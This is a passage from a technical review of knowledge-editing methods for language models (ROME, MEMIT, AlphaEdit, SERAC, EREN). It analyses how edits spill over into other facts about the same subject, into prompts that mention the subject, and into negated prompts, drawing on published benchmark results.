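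However, α measures a change at one token in one layer, and the later layers still have to turn that layer's output into an answer, so we can't tell from α alone whether the model's answer changes. An α of 0.2 could be enough to change the answer if the old and new answers are nearly tied, but not if the old one has a large lead.

### Prompts with the same beginning

The second consequence is that ROME adds exactly the same change to prompts that are identical up to the end of the edited subject's name, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of "Darrieux" depends only on the text up to that point, and both prompts have the same key there. Any difference between the answers must come from how the model processes the words after the name. This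 too is an inference from how the model and the update work. The experiments on negated prompts, described later, test whether models actually answer the two prompts differently.

An edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's native language to English should change the answer to "Danielle Darrieux's native language is" but not the answer to "Danielle Darrieux's profession is". Both prompts contain her name, however, and the edit pushes the model towards "English" at the end of the name in both. The edit therefore carries over to new wordings, but it can also affect answers to other questions about her.

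Two facts about the same subject have nearly the same key, which makes it hard to edit both. MEMIT, an extension of ROME, also takes its key from the subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) explains that when a batch contains two edits to the same subject, the layer has to map one key to two different values, and MEMIT's success rate falls considerably. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to make pairs of edits in GPT-J. When both edits were about one subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded significantly less often than when the second was about a different subject.

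The changes also appear in text unrelated to the edits. *SUIT* compares a model's hidden states on a news paragraph before and after 1,000 CounterFact edits. With both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the states generally changed most at the last token of a name, such as the "ner" in "Donner". Locate-then-edit methods take their keys from these positions, so it makes sense that the edits affect other names more than ordinary words.

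### How MEMIT and AlphaEdit limit the damage

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). ROME insists that the new value be exact. MEMIT instead treats this as one goal to balance against others, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes as the main one between the two objectives. In each layer, MEMIT minimises the squared error on old and new memories together:

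$$\min_{\hat W}\ \underbrace{\sum_{\text{old}} \|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^2}_{\text{preservation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{new}} \|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^2}_{\text{editing}}$$

Here mᵢ is the value that key kᵢ should produce. The solution adds the following matrix to W:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$$

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and R holds the gaps between their desired and current values. C₀ represents all the old memories. MEMIT estimates it from a sample of inputs, as ROME does, and weights it by λ, which is typically 15,000. With a larger λ, the edits change the old memories less.

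For a single edit in one layer, raising λ reduces the change to the target as well as to similar keys. With the keys from the earlier example and λ = 1, the target receives about 56% of the full change, the key (1, 0) receives 44% and (0, 1) receives 11%. Raising λ to 10 lowers these shares to 11%, 9% and 2%, but (1, 0) still receives 80% as much as the target. A larger λ can nevertheless be useful, because a smaller change may be enough to alter the target's answer but not a neighbour's. The calculation doesn't carry over directly to MEMIT's usual setting, with many edits and several layers. A later section covers an experiment that varies λ there.

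AlphaEdit aims for a guarantee. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and look for directions that none of these keys use, the null space of K₀. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the update. Since PK₀ = 0, the preserved facts keep their old values whatever the edit is:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Suppose that keys have three coordinates and that all the sampled keys have a zero in the third. The change AlphaEdit makes to a key's output then depends only on the key's third coordinate. If the edit's key is (1, 1, 1), the output for a sampled key such as (1, 1, 0) stays the same, even though the two keys are similar. But the output for a subject outside the sample with the key (1, 0, 1) changes as much as the target's. The projection protects the sampled keys and any other keys with a zero in the third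 coordinate.

In practice, the guarantee is approximate even for the sampled keys. There are 100,000 keys and far fewer coordinates, so the keys use almost every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01. A lower cut-off would protect more but leave less room for new facts.

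MEMIT and AlphaEdit can thus protect only what their samples represent. A little-known actress may not appear in the sample, and her key may depend on directions that the sampled text rarely uses. C⁻¹ and the null space both steer edits towards such directions. This plausibly moves some of the damage from common to rare knowledge, though that is only an inference.

Fang and colleagues found that 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B lowered CounterFact specificity from 89.5 to 67.9, while the same number of MEMIT edits lowered it to 51.6. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* reported 69.0 for AlphaEdit. On zsRE, whose control questions are unrelated to the edits, specificity didn't fall at all. AlphaEdit's projection evidently helps but doesn't fully cover CounterFact's neighbours, since their score still dropped by more than 20 points. In the reproduction, which continued to 10,000 edits,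 performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit computes the protected directions only once, from a fixed sample, while the edits keep accumulating.

Protection can also make an edit less robust. Liu and colleagues found that C⁻¹ magnifies small differences between the keys of differently worded prompts. They edited several facts about each subject together and measured how much the edit's effect varied when the wording changed. The average variation was 17.4 without C and 26.1 with it, while the edited answers could withstand only about 23.3. With C, the edit could therefore fail on a question even though it worked on the original sentence.

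### Why fine-tuning spills over too

Fine-tuning doesn't use k\* or v\*, but its weight changes also act on similar keys. In the plain version that Meng and colleagues tested, the training objective doesn't include Montesquieu.

The following explanation is an inference from how gradient descent works. When training adjusts W, each step adds a change built from the keys at all the tokens in the prompt, not only at the subject's name. The more another prompt's keys resemble these, the more the change affects it. "The mother tongue of Montesquieu is" begins with the same four words as the target prompt, so its keys at those words are identical, and its key at "is" is probably similar. Fine-tuning can therefore make the model more likely to answer "English" to mother-tongue prompts in general, which would explain the low Neighborhood Scores. Limiting how far each weight can move makes the change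 smaller but doesn't make it specific to Darrieux's name.

### Which facts cause and suffer side effects?

This is hard to study systematically in real models because nobody knows everything they have stored. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided the problem by inventing all the facts. They generated networks of facts with 200 entities and 50 relations, gave each entity and relation five names, and turned the facts into three-word sentences of the form subject, relation, object. They trained small GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 or 24 layers until about 99% of the models' answers were correct. Then they edited facts with ROME, each time replacing the object with a new entity.

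One network is an Erdős–Rényi (ER) graph, in which every pair of entities is equally likely to be linked. The other is a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph, in which a few entities have very many links and most have few, as in the real world. The table shows how often the models kept their original answers about the edited subject and about other subjects with the same relation. "Push" is the average size of the change to the layer's output. For any given edit, the size of this change is proportional to α.

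| Network | Layers | Same subject: answers kept | Same relation: answers kept | Same subject: push | Same relation: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 6 | 57.24% | 99.96% | 19.16 | 3.77 |
| ER | 12 | 39.58% | 99.75% | 8.42 | 5.33 |
| ER | 24 | 35.92% | 99.05% | 7.32 | 5.65 |
| BA | 6 | 47.57% | 99.86% | 6.37 | 3.06 |
| BA | 12 | 24.82% | 99.93% | 5.80 | 3.82 |
| BA | 24 | 16.53% | 99.80% | 5.87 | 4.70 |

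Almost all the damage was to other facts about the edited subject. These edits would have looked nearly flawless in a test with only neighbourhood prompts, even in the model that lost more than four fifths of its original answers about the edited subjects.

As the formula predicts, the push in all six models was larger for facts about the same subject than for facts with the same relation. But the size of the push doesn't fully explain why same-subject answers changed more often. In the 24-layer BA model, same-relation facts received a push about 80% as large, yet nearly all of their answers stayed the same, so later layers evidently have a large effect on whether an answer changes.

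Takahashi and colleagues found that in the BA models, accuracy dropped more after an edit when the edit's subject had more links, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match in order). In the ER models, where the number of links varies less, the correlations were 0.26 to 0.33. Some of this effect follows almost automatically if an edit mainly damages facts about its own subject, because a subject with more links has more facts to damage. Edits that moved the subject's representation further also tended to do more harm, except in the 24-layer BA model, where the correlation was about zero.

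In all six models, the facts about the edited subject whose answers changed tended to have relations more similar to the edited relation. In the 6-layer ER model, for example, the average similarity was 0.59 for these facts and 0.49 for the others. Answers in crowded parts of the model's representation space were also more likely to change in five of the six models, though the differences were mostly small. Takahashi and colleagues identify a third factor, "knowledge distortion", which was higher for facts whose answers changed. This is to be expected, because they calculate it partly from how far a fact's final representation moved during the edit.

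The setting probably exaggerates the damage to same-subject facts. Every sentence starts with the subject, so all facts under one name share exactly the same key. By contrast, "The profession of Danielle Darrieux is" begins differently from the edited prompt, so its key is slightly different. The models were tiny, and ROME was the only editor tested. Takahashi and colleagues edited the first layer because causal tracing pointed there, whereas in GPT-2 XL it pointed to a middle layer. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about Llama or Qwen, but the pattern matches what the update formula predicts for any editor that takes its key from the subject's name.

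## What happens when a prompt mentions the edited subject?

ROME's change takes full effect at the edited subject's name, which CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never contain. An edit to a fact about Danielle Darrieux therefore has little chance to affect a prompt that mentions only Montesquieu. But people who use an edited model will mention the subject, either earlier in a longer text or in a question about another fact.

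### Loud facts

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues use the term "loud facts" for edits that affect the model's answers to unrelated prompts once the subject comes up. In their example, they used ROME to edit GPT-2-medium, a 355-million-parameter model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The mention also raised the scores of words associated with Rome, such as "Vatican". The model's highest token score rose considerably too, so the edit did more than replace "Paris" with "Rome".

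The Neighborhood Score misses both effects because its prompts don't mention the Louvre and the score doesn't change when the probability of "Vatican" rises. But the researchers picked the Louvre case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common loud facts are.

### Putting the edit in front of the question

To measure this, CounterFact+ adds a sentence stating the edit before each neighbourhood prompt, so the Montesquieu prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still "French", because the added sentence is about somebody else.

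Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made one edit at a time and calculated the Neighborhood Score with and without the added sentence. These are the results for GPT-J, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns are differences.

| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
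| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The unedited model also loses 0.20. The added sentence places the word "English" just before the question, and language models tend to repeat recent words. The edit therefore doesn't explain all of ROME's drop. Subtracting the unedited model's drop leaves 0.26 for ROME, 0.22 for MEMIT and only 0.05 for constrained fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL, the same calculation gives 0.36 for ROME, 0.19 for MEMIT and 0.07 for constrained fine-tuning.

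The subtraction assumes that copying worsens the edited model's results as much as the unedited model's. But an edit could also make the model more likely to copy, and this test would count that as part of the edit's effect. CounterFact+ also cannot show whether the name or the new answer causes the worse results, since the added sentence contains both. A sentence such as "Danielle Darrieux was a film actress" would test the name alone.

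The longer prompts also change which editor looks most precise. On CounterFact, MEMIT comes first and constrained fine-tuning ties with ROME. On CounterFact+, constrained fine-tuning is clearly ahead and ROME is last. This doesn't make constrained fine-tuning the better editor, because a weak edit also has less effect on other prompts. In the 2022 tests on GPT-2 XL, fewer than half of constrained fine-tuning's edits carried over to paraphrases.

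Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' next-token probabilities. Both models receive the same prompt, so the comparison already accounts for the unedited model's copying. The table shows how many times larger the divergence was on CounterFact+ than on CounterFact.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.6 |
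| ROME | 22 | 5 |
| MEMIT | 31 | 11 |

MEMIT has the largest ratios partly because its divergence on ordinary neighbourhood prompts is very low. On GPT-J, that divergence was less than a third of constrained fine-tuning's. When the edit was placed before the prompts, MEMIT's divergence was almost twice that of constrained fine-tuning.

The ratios are more trustworthy than the absolute values, which are a few millionths, too small to fit the paper's formula. On CounterFact+, ROME changed the average gap between the probabilities of the correct and the new answer in GPT-J by 0.23. That change requires an average KL divergence of at least 0.026, but the paper reports 0.000018. Perhaps the code averaged over the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens instead of summing, which would divide every value by the same number and leave the ratios unchanged.

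### When the classifier relies on the name

The questions in CounterFact+ are still about neighbouring subjects. A same-subject prompt, such as one about Darrieux's profession, is a more direct test because the question itself contains the edited subject's name. It can also reveal unwanted effects of editors that don't change the model's weights.

SERAC, the external memory with a scope classifier, is one of these. Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of an edit and a prompt, labelled 1 if the edit should apply to the prompt and 0 if it shouldn't. The faster version of the classifier turns the edit and the prompt into separate vectors and measures the distance between them, while a slower version processes both texts together.

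In a test with ten edits at once, hard out-of-scope examples, which closely resemble the edited questions, revealed more spillover than random controls. The share of out-of-scope answers that changed was 5.4% on random controls and 10.9% on hard examples for fine-tuning, 18.7% and 25.5% for MEND, and 0.9% and 2.8% for SERAC. SERAC's classifier was right on 96.7% of the hard out-of-scope questions, but when it is wrong, it sends the question to a small second model, which answered only 4.2% of the hard out-of-scope questions correctly.

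Similar sentences can be about different subjects. In the USS Lawrence example, the hard control names a different ship, while the question that the edit should affect names USS Lawrence. A classifier could get both right just by checking whether the ship's name matches, but it would fail on any other question about USS Lawrence.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, tested for this weakness. They looked up other facts about each edited subject in Wikidata, put them into CounterFact's sentence templates and used a question-writing model to turn the results into questions. They then compared SERAC with their own method, EREN, which stores each edit as a sentence in a "notebook" and works in three steps:

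1. A search model retrieves the five notes closest to the question.
2. The language model reads these notes and either answers from them or replies that the question is unanswerable.
3. If it replies "unanswerable", it gets the question again without any notes and answers as it did before the edits.

A simpler version, one-step reading, gives the model the notes and accepts whatever it answers. In the table, "edits applied" is the percentage of in-scope questions that get the new answer after 1,024 edits. The other columns show the percentage of out-of-scope answers that stayed the same.

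| Method | Edits applied | Neighbour-subject answers kept | Same-subject answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 96.9 | 89.3 | 33.1 |
| SERAC with negative examples | 93.9 | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| One-step reading | 98.4 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| EREN | 96.9 | 97.0 | 95.9 |

SERAC and EREN apply the same share of edits, so a benchmark that only checks whether the output shifts would score them the same. It would rank one-step reading first, although that method changes most of the answers it should leave alone. Adding neighbour questions would reveal this problem with one-step reading, but SERAC would still score reasonably well. Only the same-subject questions show that SERAC changes two out of three answers about the edited subjects.

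For the second row, Chen and colleagues added similar but unaffected questions to the classifier's training as negative examples. This nearly doubled the same-subject figure and left the neighbour figure unchanged. The result supports their explanation that the classifier had learnt to treat a matching name as enough for an edit to apply. It also shows that keeping edits outside the weights doesn't prevent spillover if the system wrongly identifies which questions an edit covers.

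The comparison is somewhat unfair to SERAC, whose classifier was trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact questions without further training. EREN doesn't require training a classifier, but it uses a much larger model to judge relevance.

When Chen and colleagues checked 128 samples by hand, they also found that 36.9% of the out-of-scope examples had the wrong label. One was a question about what language Danielle Darrieux speaks, and an edit to her mother tongue could well affect the answer. They removed such cases with a model trained to judge whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another, and a second check by hand found no errors. However, EREN decides whether a note is relevant in much the same way. The filter may therefore have removed the questions that would have been hardest for EREN, which would inflate its 95.9% score.

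### Changing one attribute of a person

An edit can cause wrong answers to other questions about the same subject even when the new answer doesn't appear in the output. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Seesaw-CF, part of which tests how editing one attribute of a person affects another. For instance, after editing a person's gender, they compared the probabilities the model gave to different fields of work for that person. The model passed if the correct field was the most probable candidate. "Female" isn't a field of work, so making it more probable could not directly cause the model to fail this test.

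The table shows some of their results for GPT-J as percentages of correct answers.

| Edited attribute | Tested attribute | Before the edit | Constrained fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Field of work | 24 | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Place of birth | Field of work | 22 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 18 | 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 28 | 27 | 11 | 20 |
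| Field of work | Gender | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

After MEMIT changed people's gender in GPT-J, the model lost more than two thirds of its correct answers about their field of work, which the edits should not have affected. After MEND made the same kind of edit, the model lost almost all of them. Constrained fine-tuning did less harm, but Halevy and colleagues noticed in a spot check that its edits often did not appear in the text the model wrote.

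The damage depends on the model as well as the editor. When the researchers used MEMIT on four newer models, editing gender lowered accuracy on field of work by 32 percentage points in Llama 2, 31 in Mistral and 33 in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, but only 6 in the chat version of Llama 2. Editing citizenship in that chat version raised accuracy on field of work by 4 points.

In contrast, answers about gender hardly changed, whatever the edit was. They are also much harder to change, because the test allows only two answers and a first name often indicates the right one, so the model probably favored the correct answer strongly before the edit. Accuracy on field of work has the same weakness as accuracy on zsRE's control questions. GPT-J was wrong about most people's work before the edits, so the edits could have changed considerably more answers than the table shows.

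Halevy and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that the models' representations of gender, nationality and occupation are entangled, so that an edit can bring out social biases. Accuracy figures alone can't establish this, because accuracy would also fall if an edit damaged everything the model contained about a person, without favouring any stereotype. Their interpretation would have more support if, after an edit from male to female, the wrong answers moved towards fields that people associate with women.

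The longer texts they studied provide some evidence of that kind. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. The annotators found significantly more sexism after edits to gender, and more xenophobia and racism after edits to citizenship. One description, written after an edit to the physicist Arthur Schawlow's gender, began by calling him "a female cat". This is demeaning, but it also suggests that the edit damaged the model's information about who Schawlow was.

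### Measurements on newer models

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compare three tests in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They made single edits from a set of 1,683 facts and calculated the usual Neighborhood Score, the same score with the edit stated before each prompt (as in CounterFact+), and a Relation Score for prompts about the edited subject. The Relation Score is the share of these prompts on which the correct answer is more probable than the edit's new answer. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model should still give the tower's actual colour a higher probability than "New York" as the completion of "The color of Eiffel Tower is".

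This standard is easy to meet because "New York" is not a colour. The results are percentages and include PMET, a locate-then-edit method related to MEMIT.

| Model | Editor | Neighborhood Score | Same, with the edit in front | Relation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | None | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| | ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| | MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| | PMET | 81.5 | 39.8 | 27.7 |
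| Llama-3-8B | None | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| | ROME | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| | MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |
| | PMET | 81.1 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | None | 80.6 | 58.3 | 83.8 |
| | ROME | 72.7 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| | MEMIT | 77.5 | 16.2 | 35.2 |
| | PMET | 74.2 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

A single MEMIT edit lowers Llama-3-8B's Neighborhood Score by fewer than 5 points on average, but lowers its Relation Score by 75 points. The efficacy and paraphrase scores don't show this drop, since both were above 99% for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B. The edited model behaves much like the imaginary Editor C, which answered "English" to everything about Darrieux. The GPT-J figures in the middle column are close to those from 2023, although the two groups used different sets of facts.

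Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had seen tentative signs that the problem is smaller in larger models, but they couldn't test models above 6 billion parameters. GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models here, doesn't fit that pattern. It has the worst scores when the edit is placed before the prompt, though its unedited score is only slightly lower than the others'. Three models from different families aren't enough to establish a trend with size, but these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models.

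### How a mention of the subject takes over the answer

Attention lets a name in one sentence affect the answer to a question in the next. At each token, attention weights determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token. Later layers can therefore pick up ROME's change from the end of the subject's name, whatever the question is about.

Wang and colleagues found that edited models take too much information from this position, a problem they call attention drift. They edited GPT-J with ROME and compared the attention weights at the prompt's last token before and after editing. The new answer tended to be more probable when these weights had shifted more. The correlation was 0.49 for neighbourhood prompts preceded by the edit and 0.62 for same-subject prompts.

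Stronger edits could increase both the change in attention and the spillover, which would make the two correlate even if neither caused the other. To test for causation, the researchers ran the edited model but replaced its attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model. The probability of the wrong new answer fell by 54% on one of the two tests and by 90% on the other, so the changed attention is a cause of the spillover.

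Their remedy adds a penalty to the search for the edit's new value. The penalty applies to attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) that attend to the subject more than any head in the same layer of the unedited model did. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, the penalty raised the Relation Score from 29.4 to 47.7 and lowered the paraphrase score from 99.5 to 96.9. That is a good tradeoff, but the edited model's Relation Score is still 45 points below the unedited model's.

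Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT edits work through the excessive attention itself, which may limit how well the remedy works. In their account, the original fact stays in the model, but the edit writes such a strong signal at the subject's name that later layers attend to it and never retrieve the fact.

To test this, Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero in the edited layer. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the layer's weights made the model favour the old answer again on 82% of edits not used to train the mask. The mask removed the extra attention in later layers and left the contributions of the later MLPs largely unchanged. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%.

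If Holmov and colleagues are right, an editor of this kind can't eliminate the spillover without weakening the edit. Wang and colleagues' results suggest it can at least be reduced, since their penalty lowered attention to the subject and efficacy was still 99.8%. The edit therefore doesn't need all of the extra attention. More than a third of edits also succeeded with the mask in place, so Holmov and colleagues' description of the mechanism as "necessary" is a little strong. Their figures for Llama-3.2 are harder to interpret, because the new answer's average probability after an edit was only about 0.0002, which is strangely low for edits that supposedly dominate the output.

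### Do the latest editors still have this problem?

ROME, MEMIT and PMET edits clearly affect answers to other prompts that mention the edited subject, including on Llama-3-8B. The evidence for AlphaEdit is less direct. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that unedited models give the facts they recall an average probability of 39% to 52%, depending on the model, while facts inserted by AlphaEdit or a similar editor called EMMET reached 98% to 99%. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because the search for the new value continues long after the new answer has become the most likely one. These figures come from the edits' own prompts and don't include other questions about the same subject.

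AlphaEdit's method gives some reason to expect spillover there too. Questions about Darrieux's profession and her mother tongue have almost the same key, so there is no obvious way for AlphaEdit's projection to change the answer to the second without also changing the answer to the first. This is an inference from the method, and a Relation Score for AlphaEdit would settle it.

An edit can make the new answer highly probable on questions that share only part of the edit's content. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) tested GPT-J on questions that require combining the edited fact with another, so the new answer is normally wrong. If an edit changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English, for example, "English" is the wrong answer to a question about which branch of languages her mother tongue belongs to. On these questions, the new answer's average probability rose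 from 0.27% before editing to 41.03% after ROME edits. The test set, CounterFactPlus, is separate from CounterFact+.

Some of the newest work treats same-subject facts as a standard part of the problem. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) includes a score for whether an edit to the musician Prince's sibling leaves unrelated facts about Prince unchanged. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses such facts in the editing method itself. When the method edits a model's answer for who is president of the United States, it also lists facts to preserve, including the country's capital, currency and language. This list can only protect the relations someone thought to include, so a fair test of the method would need same-subject questions from outside the list.

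## Does the edit follow the meaning of the question?

Every paraphrase in CounterFact has the same right answer as its target prompt, but broader generalisation tests use prompts with a different one. Some of these prompts test facts that follow from the edit, such as which branch of languages Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue belongs to. Others keep nearly all the words of the target prompt but change its meaning, for example by adding "not".

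An edit fails these tests if the model still answers a related question from the old fact, or if it gives the new answer to a question where that answer is wrong.

| Prompt after the edit | Suitable answer | Typical answer if the edit hasn't spread | Typical answer if it has spread too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue belongs to the branch of languages called | Germanic | Romance | English |
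| True or false: Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English | true | false | – |
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not | French, among others | – | English |
| The profession of Danielle Darrieux is | actress | – | English |

If a score only counts right and wrong answers, "Romance" and "English" in the first row count as the same mistake, even though correcting "Romance" requires a wider edit and correcting "English" requires a narrower one.

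### Facts that follow from the edit

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) built RippleEdits, a test set for the consequences of an edit. Their running example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six criteria cover what should and shouldn't change. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after edits to facts about popular subjects.

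| Criterion | Example question after the edit | Right answer | ROME | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label | 16.2 | 67.6 |
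| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before | 20.6 | 78.0 |

In-context editing leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in front of the question, in a sentence that begins "Imagine that".

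The edits, drawn from Wikidata, consist of 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 false edits to randomly chosen facts and 1,000 false edits to facts about popular subjects. These add up to 4,000, though the paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000. Cohen and colleagues wrote sentence templates and logical rules for 54 relations by hand and used them to generate roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. They scored only edits that had succeeded on the target prompt, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had got right before the edit. Missing background knowledge, such as who founded Paisley Park Records, therefore can't explain the low scores.

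ROME carried the edit over to the subject's other names every time, but to the other consequences on only 16% to 37% of questions. These low scores appear to be failures to spread the edit. The unedited model would score 100 on relation specificity by construction, so ROME's edits made it lose about four out of five answers that had nothing to do with the edit. In-context editing did much better at both spreading the edit and keeping unrelated answers, but the sentence it puts in front of the question still made the model lose 22% of those answers. The perfect preservation scores are less reliable because this subset has only about one preservation question for every two edits.

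The results depended heavily on which facts were edited. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for logical generalisation on facts about randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% on facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that facts about popular subjects have more consequences, which makes them harder to edit consistently. ROME also tended to score higher on larger models, up to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters. These models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

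Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits. In 20.5% of them the model gave its original answer, as if the edit had never happened. In 45% it avoided the question with a word such as "unknown", and in 34.5% it named something wrong or produced unrelated text. The 20.5% figure is somewhat low, because the sample presumably includes relation specificity questions, where the original answer is correct and can't count as an error. Still, a low score on implied facts doesn't prove that the model would still give its old answers, since the edit may have damaged them without replacing them.

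RippleEdits also shows how hard it is to decide what follows from an edit. The table lists Prince's mother as a fact that should stay the same when the edit gives him a new sibling, Carminowe. But a rule later in the same paper gives siblings the same mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. Both choices are defensible, since most siblings share a mother but some half-siblings do not. *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* traces such difficulties to the philosophy of belief revision, where philosophers have looked for decades for a simple account of what else to change when one belief changes.

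RippleEdits questions stay within two steps of the edited fact. The set has no distant controls, such as a question about the population of Poland after an edit to the capital of France. It was meant to supplement CounterFact, and that is still roughly its role. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats RippleEdits and MQuAKE as tests of something beyond the three traditional criteria.

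### Adding "not" to the prompt

Negation is a simpler test because the model doesn't have to combine two facts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, from October 2025, applied it to nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit. For each of four datasets, the researchers made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, once in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and once in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had the edited models complete each target prompt as written ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is") and again with "not" added at the end, and counted how often the completion exactly matched the new answer.

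They also negated the prompt used for the edit itself. They gave the editor "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" as the target prompt and "English" as the new answer, then had the edited model complete the prompt without "not". The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer after MEMIT edits.

| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
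|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

A model that treated the edit as a fact would score high in the first column and close to zero in the other two. On CounterFact, the MEMIT-edited model instead completed more than two thirds of the negated prompts with the answer that "not" rules out. Models edited with the other eight methods did so on 66.9% to 76.7% of the prompts, and MEMIT's rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 72.2%. The standard scores miss this because none of them uses negated prompts.

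The way the editor works helps explain the last column. It receives only a string of text and a word to make likely after it, so its objective doesn't represent that the sentence is a denial. The edit also makes the same change at Darrieux's name in the plain and negated prompts, so making "English" more likely after one tends to make it more likely after the other.

The results on Wiki-Counterfact don't fit the researchers' claim that all nine methods "collapse entirely" under negation on all four datasets. The new answer followed "not" on only 4.2% to 8.2% of its prompts on Llama-3-8B, depending on the editor, and on at most 14.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also write that error rates were usually higher on this dataset than on the others, but their tables show that they were far lower.

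A low score here doesn't establish that the model understood the negation, because the completion also fails to match if the model continues with some third word. "Not" evidently changed which word came first, but when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers instead, the new answer was still more likely than the old one on 80.3% of the negated Wiki-Counterfact prompts.

### Would an unedited model do any better?

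The study reports no results for unedited models on negated prompts. This is a serious gap, because language models often handle "not" badly. If the unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", it makes the same mistake with a fact from its ordinary training. We should then expect it to do so with a newly installed fact too, however well the edit worked.

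This is a realistic worry. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight unedited models, including Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, on pairs of questions, one plain and one negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.

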